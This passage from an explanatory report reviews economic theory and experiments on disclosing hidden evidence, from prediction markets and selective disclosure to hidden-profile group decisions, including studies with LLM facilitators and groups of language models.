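This scheme can fail in the fair-coin example. Ines arrives first and can write down what her coin shows. The supervisor's forecast stays at 50 per cent whether or not she does, so she earns nothing, whatever the multiplier. If writing takes her any effort, she doesn't write. Omar then arrives with a coin that is equally uninformative on its own, and the supervisor never learns the answer.

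The model excludes this case by assuming that the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. The coins are independent before anyone knows the outcome, but once we know they match, one coin determines the other. With the model's assumption, the listener can multiply the odds from each new piece, as Ruth did, so a piece that matters in combination also matters by itself. The assumption also makes facts substitutes under the logarithmic rule, so it describes situations in which people would have been willing to speak early anyway.

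The extra payment from later scores would solve the problem, although Srinivasan and colleagues propose it for a different purpose. If Ines records her coin, Omar can work out the answer and the supervisor's score rises by 0.69. If Ines received a tenth of that rise, she would gain 0.069, which is enough if she would write down her coin for less. She would also have no reason to lie, since reporting a false coin would make the supervisor certain of the wrong answer. The decision maker pays more in total, because Omar still collects the full improvement.

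### Questions that nobody can settle

All these payments depend on a known outcome, but many groups need advice on questions that will have no clear answer for years, if ever. Srinivasan and colleagues sketch a version for such questions. After each report, the process ends with a small fixed probability, and the last forecast is then treated as the truth. Experts earn money for moving the forecast towards that last one. If the chance of stopping is 5 per cent, an expert who misleads the others has only a 5 per cent chance of being the last to report, and on average about 19 more experts will follow, any of whom can correct the mistake. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that this version might help people train and oversee AI systems on tasks where humans cannot easily check the answers. They also think a language model could act as the supervisor, since it can read a great many explanations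 and needs no payment.

Osipov and Osipov use a market instead of a supervisor. Participants start with equal amounts of play money, trade a contract on a scientific hypothesis, and can post evidence in a public chat. The market closes only after a quiet period whose length everyone knows. A random draw then decides whether the contract pays, and the probability that it pays equals the final price. Organisers can give real rewards in proportion to each participant's final play money.

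Suppose, as at the start of this report, that three explanations are equally likely, and that one expert has ruled out the second and another has ruled out the third. Traders who know only the public facts keep the price of the first explanation at ⅓. The expert who has ruled out the second explanation buys at that price and posts the proof, and the price rises to ½. The other expert buys at ½ and posts the other proof, and the price rises to 1. Both profit, and the chat contains the complete argument for the first explanation. Neither could have profited by trading silently, because the other traders would see no evidence behind the purchase and push the price back down.

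The payout depends on the price, not on the truth, so honest trading works only if traders expect it of each other. If everyone expects the others to price the contract at the probability the public evidence supports, the contract does pay with that probability, and each trader should price it that way too. But the same payout rule would also sustain a price of 90 per cent, whatever the evidence, if everyone expected the price to end there. Osipov and Osipov rely on a public invitation to trade as if the truth decided the outcome. They also assume that nobody believes claims without proof, and that there are enough traders with only public information to hold the price steady. Their formal proof covers experts who do not think about what other experts might know. They offer arguments, but no proof, for more suspicious or strategic participants.

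An expert who holds several facts can profit from each in turn, even when they point in opposite directions. The expert buys before posting good news and sells before posting bad news, and so discloses both.

With the fair coins, posting one doesn't move the price, so an expert gains nothing by doing it. Osipov and Osipov prove that the market either settles the hypothesis or brings out all the evidence if each fact rules out only ways the hypothesis could be true or only ways it could be false. A coin does both, since heads rules out one way for the coins to match and one way for them to differ. Osipov and Osipov argue that cases where no single fact moves the probability are rare. With the slightly unfair coins, each fact moves the price a little, so the expert who posts first gains something, but the one who posts second gains far more. Both therefore have a reason to wait, but the quiet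 period limits how long they can, because a small profit is better than none when the market is about to close.

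## What experiments find

The theory of disclosure relies on two assumptions. The first is that if an agent gains from a favourable decision, the decision maker will treat the agent's silence as bad news. The second is that if everyone on a panel wants the same thing and talking has no downside, members will tell each other what they know. In experiments, both assumptions partly fail, for different reasons, so a rule that corrects one failure may not help with the other.

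### Does silence count as bad news?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unraveling with a game in which an agent privately learns a fact and chooses whether to disclose it to a decision maker. Agents disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unraveling stopped partway. Many decision makers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

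The agents seem to have understood this. When asked, they predicted decision makers' behavior accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. Suppose the panel offers a silent Lena 2.2, when full scepticism would mean an offer of 1. Types 1 and 2 then gain by staying silent, while types 3 and 4 disclose their evidence. The silent candidates are worth 1.5 on average, so the panel overpays them by 0.7. Unraveling resumes only if the panel cuts its offer below 2, which it may not do unless it learns what silent candidates were worth. Evaluators in Avoyan and Onuchic's card game were also too generous toward people who decided alone and stayed silent.

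Agents often have several facts that they could disclose separately. In the experiment in Farina and Leccese's *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, agents disclosed more bad news when they had two attributes to report instead of one. They expected decision makers to be especially suspicious of someone who reported only one attribute, but decision makers did not become more sceptical.

### Choosing which evidence to show

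People who have more evidence than they can show may not need to stay silent to mislead others, because they can show only the most favorable evidence. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) compared these two ways of misleading people in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*.

Each round used a red or a yellow urn, with equal probability. In the red urn, 45 per cent of the balls carried the letter A and 10 per cent the letter D. In the yellow urn, 10 per cent carried A and 45 per cent D. The letters B and C were weaker evidence of the urn's colour. The agent saw the colour of the urn and some balls drawn from it, and could show the decision maker at most one of those balls in some sessions and up to three in others. The decision maker then stated the probability that the urn was red. Decision makers earned more on average when the stated probability was more accurate, and agents earned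 more when it was higher.

The game had six versions. In three, the agent could show one ball and had 1, 10 or 50 to choose from. In the other three, the agent could show three balls and had 3, 10 or 50 to choose from. The 414 participants, all students at Columbia University or New York University, each played 30 rounds of one version with changing partners. After every round they learned the colour of the urn and which balls the agent had held. The main results come from the last 15 rounds.

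A ball marked A is strong evidence if the agent had only one ball, favouring a red urn by 4.5 to 1, so the decision maker should put the chance of red at 82 per cent. If the agent picked it from 50 balls, it is almost no evidence, because more than 99 per cent of agents with a yellow urn would also have an A to show. A decision maker who expects every agent to show their best ball should then answer about 50 per cent. In the experiment, the average answer was 82 per cent with one ball and 64 per cent with 50, so people allowed for the agent's choice, but not enough.

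Most agents behaved roughly as the theory predicts, and 56 per cent did exactly what it predicts in at least four-fifths of the last 15 rounds. An agent with only one ball loses nothing by hiding a D, since silence already suggests a D, but should show anything better. The theory predicts that these agents would show their ball at least 78 per cent of the time, but they showed it only 66 per cent of the time. Agents with 10 or 50 balls to choose from almost never stayed silent.

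In the one-ball game, decision makers overestimated the chance of red by about 10 percentage points when the agent showed nothing. Their errors were about as large when the agent had picked one ball to show out of many. But the agent showed nothing in only a third of the one-ball rounds, while decision makers saw picked evidence in nearly every round with 10 or 50 balls. Picking what to show therefore caused more error overall than hiding evidence. Farina and colleagues can reproduce this pattern with a simple model in which some people reason correctly and the rest take whatever they see at face value.

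The table shows how much information reached decision makers, measured as the correlation between the urn's colour and the stated probability. A correlation of 1 would mean that decision makers always knew the colour, and 0 would mean that their answers were no better than chance.

| Balls the agent could show | Balls the agent had | Theory | If decision makers had read the evidence correctly | What decision makers achieved |
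|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

A larger pool of evidence can help at first. Agents with ten balls can show three As 7 per cent of the time if the urn is yellow and 90 per cent if it is red, so three As favour red by about 13 to 1. With 50 balls, 89 per cent of agents with a yellow urn can show three As, and the odds fall to about 1.1 to 1. The predicted correlation rises from 0.69 to 0.84 and then drops to 0.22. The evidence agents showed followed the same pattern, but decision makers gained almost nothing from the initial improvement.

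In the fourth column, agents with 50 balls revealed much more than the theory predicts. A minority of them seem to have disliked misleading people. When the urn was red they showed their best balls, but when it was yellow they often showed their worst. In the game with three balls to show out of 50, this group made up 17 per cent of agents and earned 51 points a round, while those who followed the theory earned 65. Earlier disclosure experiments could hardly have detected such people, because the theory already predicted full disclosure and agents could not reveal more than that.

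Farina and colleagues made sure participants always knew how many balls the agent had, so that mistakes could not come from wrong beliefs about the size of the pool. The experiment therefore cannot show how well people allow for selection when they have to guess how much they are not seeing, as newspaper readers do when they don't know how many stories the editor turned down.

### Rules that require disclosure

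Governments often respond to hidden evidence by making disclosure compulsory. Farina and colleagues simulated such a rule for the one-ball game, using the behaviour they had observed. The correlation stayed at 0.32 if decision makers kept interpreting each ball as before. It rose to 0.34 if knowing that nobody had hidden anything led them to interpret the evidence correctly on average.

Requiring agents to show a ball helps only a little, partly because it also stops those who dislike misleading people from withholding misleading evidence. Without the rule, some of them had a good ball from a yellow urn and chose not to show it, which helped the decision maker. When agents can pick from 10 or 50 balls, the rule changes almost nothing, since they already show one. Letting them show three balls instead of one raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62 with 10 balls, but brought no gain with 50.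 A recruiter could ask for two references instead of one, but would have more to read.

Field studies also find that businesses hide more than the theory predicts. Farina and colleagues cite Mathios (2000) on nutrition labels and Jin and Leslie (2003) on restaurant hygiene grades. Los Angeles County began issuing grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998, and Jin and Leslie credited them with a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined that claim with better data. They found the same apparent fall in other southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading, because a large salmonella outbreak had pushed up the earlier figures. Their reanalysis does not settle whether restaurants had been hiding poor scores.

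Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what information a silent business had or what it would have lost by disclosing it. A restaurant that doesn't post its grade might be hiding a bad one, or its owner might think customers don't care. Compulsory disclosure can also change the facts it reveals. In another study that Farina and colleagues cite, report cards on heart surgery led hospitals and surgeons to avoid high-risk patients, and sicker patients did worse.

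### Does a binding rule change anything?

Hart and colleagues proved that a binding rule gives no advantage in models like the one with the dean and the professors. Osun and Ozbay (2025), in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, tested this in the laboratory and found that a binding rule did help. When decision makers could fix the rewards in advance, agents received more overall, and the rewards matched their true worth more closely.

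Osun and Ozbay attribute the result to lying aversion. Some people disclose evidence against themselves even though it lowers their reward, and a decision maker who can commit to a rule can use this.

We can see how by changing the dean's problem slightly. Professors without a letter are worth 60 (in thousands of dollars), those with a rejection letter are worth 30, and there are twice as many of the first kind. Suppose that hiding a rejection feels as bad as losing 10. Without a binding rule, the dean pays 30 to anyone who shows a rejection and 50 to anyone who shows nothing. Hiding the letter is then worth 50 − 10 = 40, more than the 30 for showing it, so professors hide it.

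A dean who can commit to a rule could offer 53.3 to professors who show no letter and 43.3 to those who show a rejection. Professors with a rejection are then just willing to show it, because hiding it would feel exactly as bad as losing the extra 10 in salary. Both kinds of professor get a salary closer to their worth, and the dean's average squared error falls from 200 to 89. The rule has to be binding because the dean would want to pay only 30 after seeing a rejection. If hiding a letter felt as bad as losing more than 30, professors would show it without any rule, and commitment would again add nothing.

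The theorem still holds, but it assumes that agents care only about the size of the reward, and some participants evidently cared about how they got it.

### When everybody wants the same thing

All these agents had something to gain by hiding evidence. Psychologists study groups whose members have no such incentive by giving them a hidden profile. This is a decision in which the facts that all members share favour one option, and the facts that only one member holds favour another. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three people and two candidates.

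| Candidate | Facts that everyone knows | Extra facts that each person holds | What one person sees | What the group holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 against | 2 for | 2 for, 3 against | 6 for, 3 against |
| B | 3 for | 2 against | 3 for, 2 against | 3 for, 6 against |

Each person prefers B, so they would all vote for the wrong option. They can discover that A is better only by sharing their evidence.

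Groups are bad at sharing evidence that only some members have. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had every fact, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *Consilience* (2026) reports that the meta-analysis also found that groups spent much more of their discussion on common information than on unique information.

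The Psychologist describes another meta-analysis, by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch, of 72 studies and 4,795 groups. Groups that shared more unique information tended to make better decisions, but groups that talked more tended to share less of it. These correlations don't prove that talking more makes groups share less unique information, since a group that is stuck may also talk for longer.

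### Forgetting instead of hiding

Stasser and Titus ran the original hidden-profile experiment in 1985, asking groups to choose among candidates for political office. The participants had no money at stake and did not all value the same qualities in a candidate. When the facts they were given should have led all of them to prefer the same inferior candidate, only 67 per cent did so before the discussion. Some groups might therefore have failed to choose the best candidate because of real differences of opinion.

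Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, repeated the experiment with payments that removed this explanation. Each candidate had 16 characteristics, rated positive, neutral or negative, and each of the four group members saw ten of them. Each positive characteristic of the chosen candidate earned every member $1, and each negative one cost every member 50 cents. This time 90 per cent preferred the expected candidate before the discussion. Participants had three minutes to study their sheets and then had to hand them in.

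Groups that had to discuss the candidates from memory chose the best one less often than random guessing would have. When participants could keep their information sheets during the discussion, nearly all groups chose correctly. Nobody had a reason to hide anything in either case, so the difference came from memory.

A calculation for one round shows how much memory matters. The best candidate had eight positive ratings, each known to one person, and four negative ratings known to everyone. A rival had four positive ratings known to everyone and four negative ratings, each known to one person. The best candidate was worth $6 and the rival $2. Suppose each member remembers each fact half the time and everyone shares what they remember.

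| Fact | Chance that at least one member remembers it |
|---|---|
| Known to one member | 50% |
| Known to all four members | 94% |

On average the group then recalls 4 positive and 3.75 negative ratings for the best candidate, worth $2.13, and 3.75 positive and 2 negative ratings for the rival, worth $2.75. The rival looks better even though every member has been completely open.

Lightle and colleagues then cut the number of characteristics, so that groups could have found the best candidate a little over 75 per cent of the time if they had pooled what they remembered. They found it only 35 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute most of this gap to mistakes. The others can correct Ines if she misremembers a fact that everyone has read, but not if only she has read it. Corrections therefore favour the inferior candidate, whose strengths everyone knows. Groups also spend some of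 their time on shared facts because members have to settle which version is right.

Psychologists have also found that people tend to interpret new facts in favour of the option they already prefer. This tendency may be strong enough to make almost half of groups fail even if they share all their information. Participants in Lightle and colleagues' experiment had little room for it because they had a formula for adding up the ratings, but a panel weighing a reference against an interview would not have one.

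Sceptical beliefs would make matters worse in these groups. If Ines doesn't mention a reference, she may have forgotten it, so the others would be wrong to conclude that it must be bad for the candidate she likes. Rewards for disclosure would not address the cause either, since members already gain from the right choice. Letting people bring their notes is easy and solves the memory problem, but it would not have helped with the agents with urns, who could see all their balls when they chose what to show.

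### A facilitator who doesn't know the answer

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), Córdova, Chiang and colleagues tried to improve the discussion itself. They had 138 groups of three chat online about three candidates for a university post. Everyone knew four facts about each candidate, and each member also knew two that the others didn't. Members earned a bonus if all three voted for the best candidate.

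Some groups had help from a language model. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus, but it had no information about the candidates beyond what the members wrote. It messaged either the whole group or each member privately.

| Help for the group | Groups that chose correctly | Private facts about the best candidate that came out (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
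| None | 15 of 46 (33%) | 1.7 |
| Private messages to each member | 26 of 46 (57%) | 1.9 |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 of 46 (57%) | 2.3 |

Both kinds of help raised the success rate by the same amount, but only messages to the whole group led members to mention more private facts about the best candidate by a statistically significant margin. Better disclosure therefore can't fully explain the improvement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator voted unanimously more often. Some of the improvement may have come from members agreeing more readily once they were considering the right answer. Even with messages to the whole group, most of the private facts about the best candidate never came up.

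### Groups of language models

Researchers can also run these experiments with language models as the group members, which makes it possible to control exactly what each member knows. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces 65 hidden-profile tasks and tests 15 models on them. In one task, four models have to choose where to send people during a flood. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, and that the other two places have shelter and supplies. Each also has one private fact, such as that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, the private facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel to the other two places.

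A single model with all the facts chose correctly 81 per cent of the time, while groups did so 30 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best group result, at 67 per cent. The researchers also tested people on three of the tasks and found the same kind of gap.

| Who decided | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 39% | 60% |
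| GPT-4.1 | 1% | 23% | 73% |

The researchers had not told the models that others held different facts. Telling them this raised GPT-4.1's result on these tasks to 37 per cent, and asking them to share everything raised it to 47 per cent. Larger groups did worse. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although the tasks also differed between group sizes.

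To find out whether the models failed to mention facts or failed to use them, Li and colleagues changed the procedure on 18 tasks:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra model summarises each round | 24% | 71% |
| Each model shares one or two facts and a doubt about the leading option, then they decide | 80% | 73% |
| Each model's first message contains everything it knows | 93% | 98% |

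Once the facts were shared, both models nearly always chose correctly, so free discussion had failed mainly because the facts were never shared. The summaries helped less because they can only repeat what somebody has already said. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better in free discussion.

The researchers could guarantee full disclosure because they knew what information each model had and added it to the first message themselves. The chair of a hiring panel can ask members to list every fact before anyone names a favourite, which should help those who would otherwise forget. But the chair can't tell whether a member has left out a file that makes them look bad.
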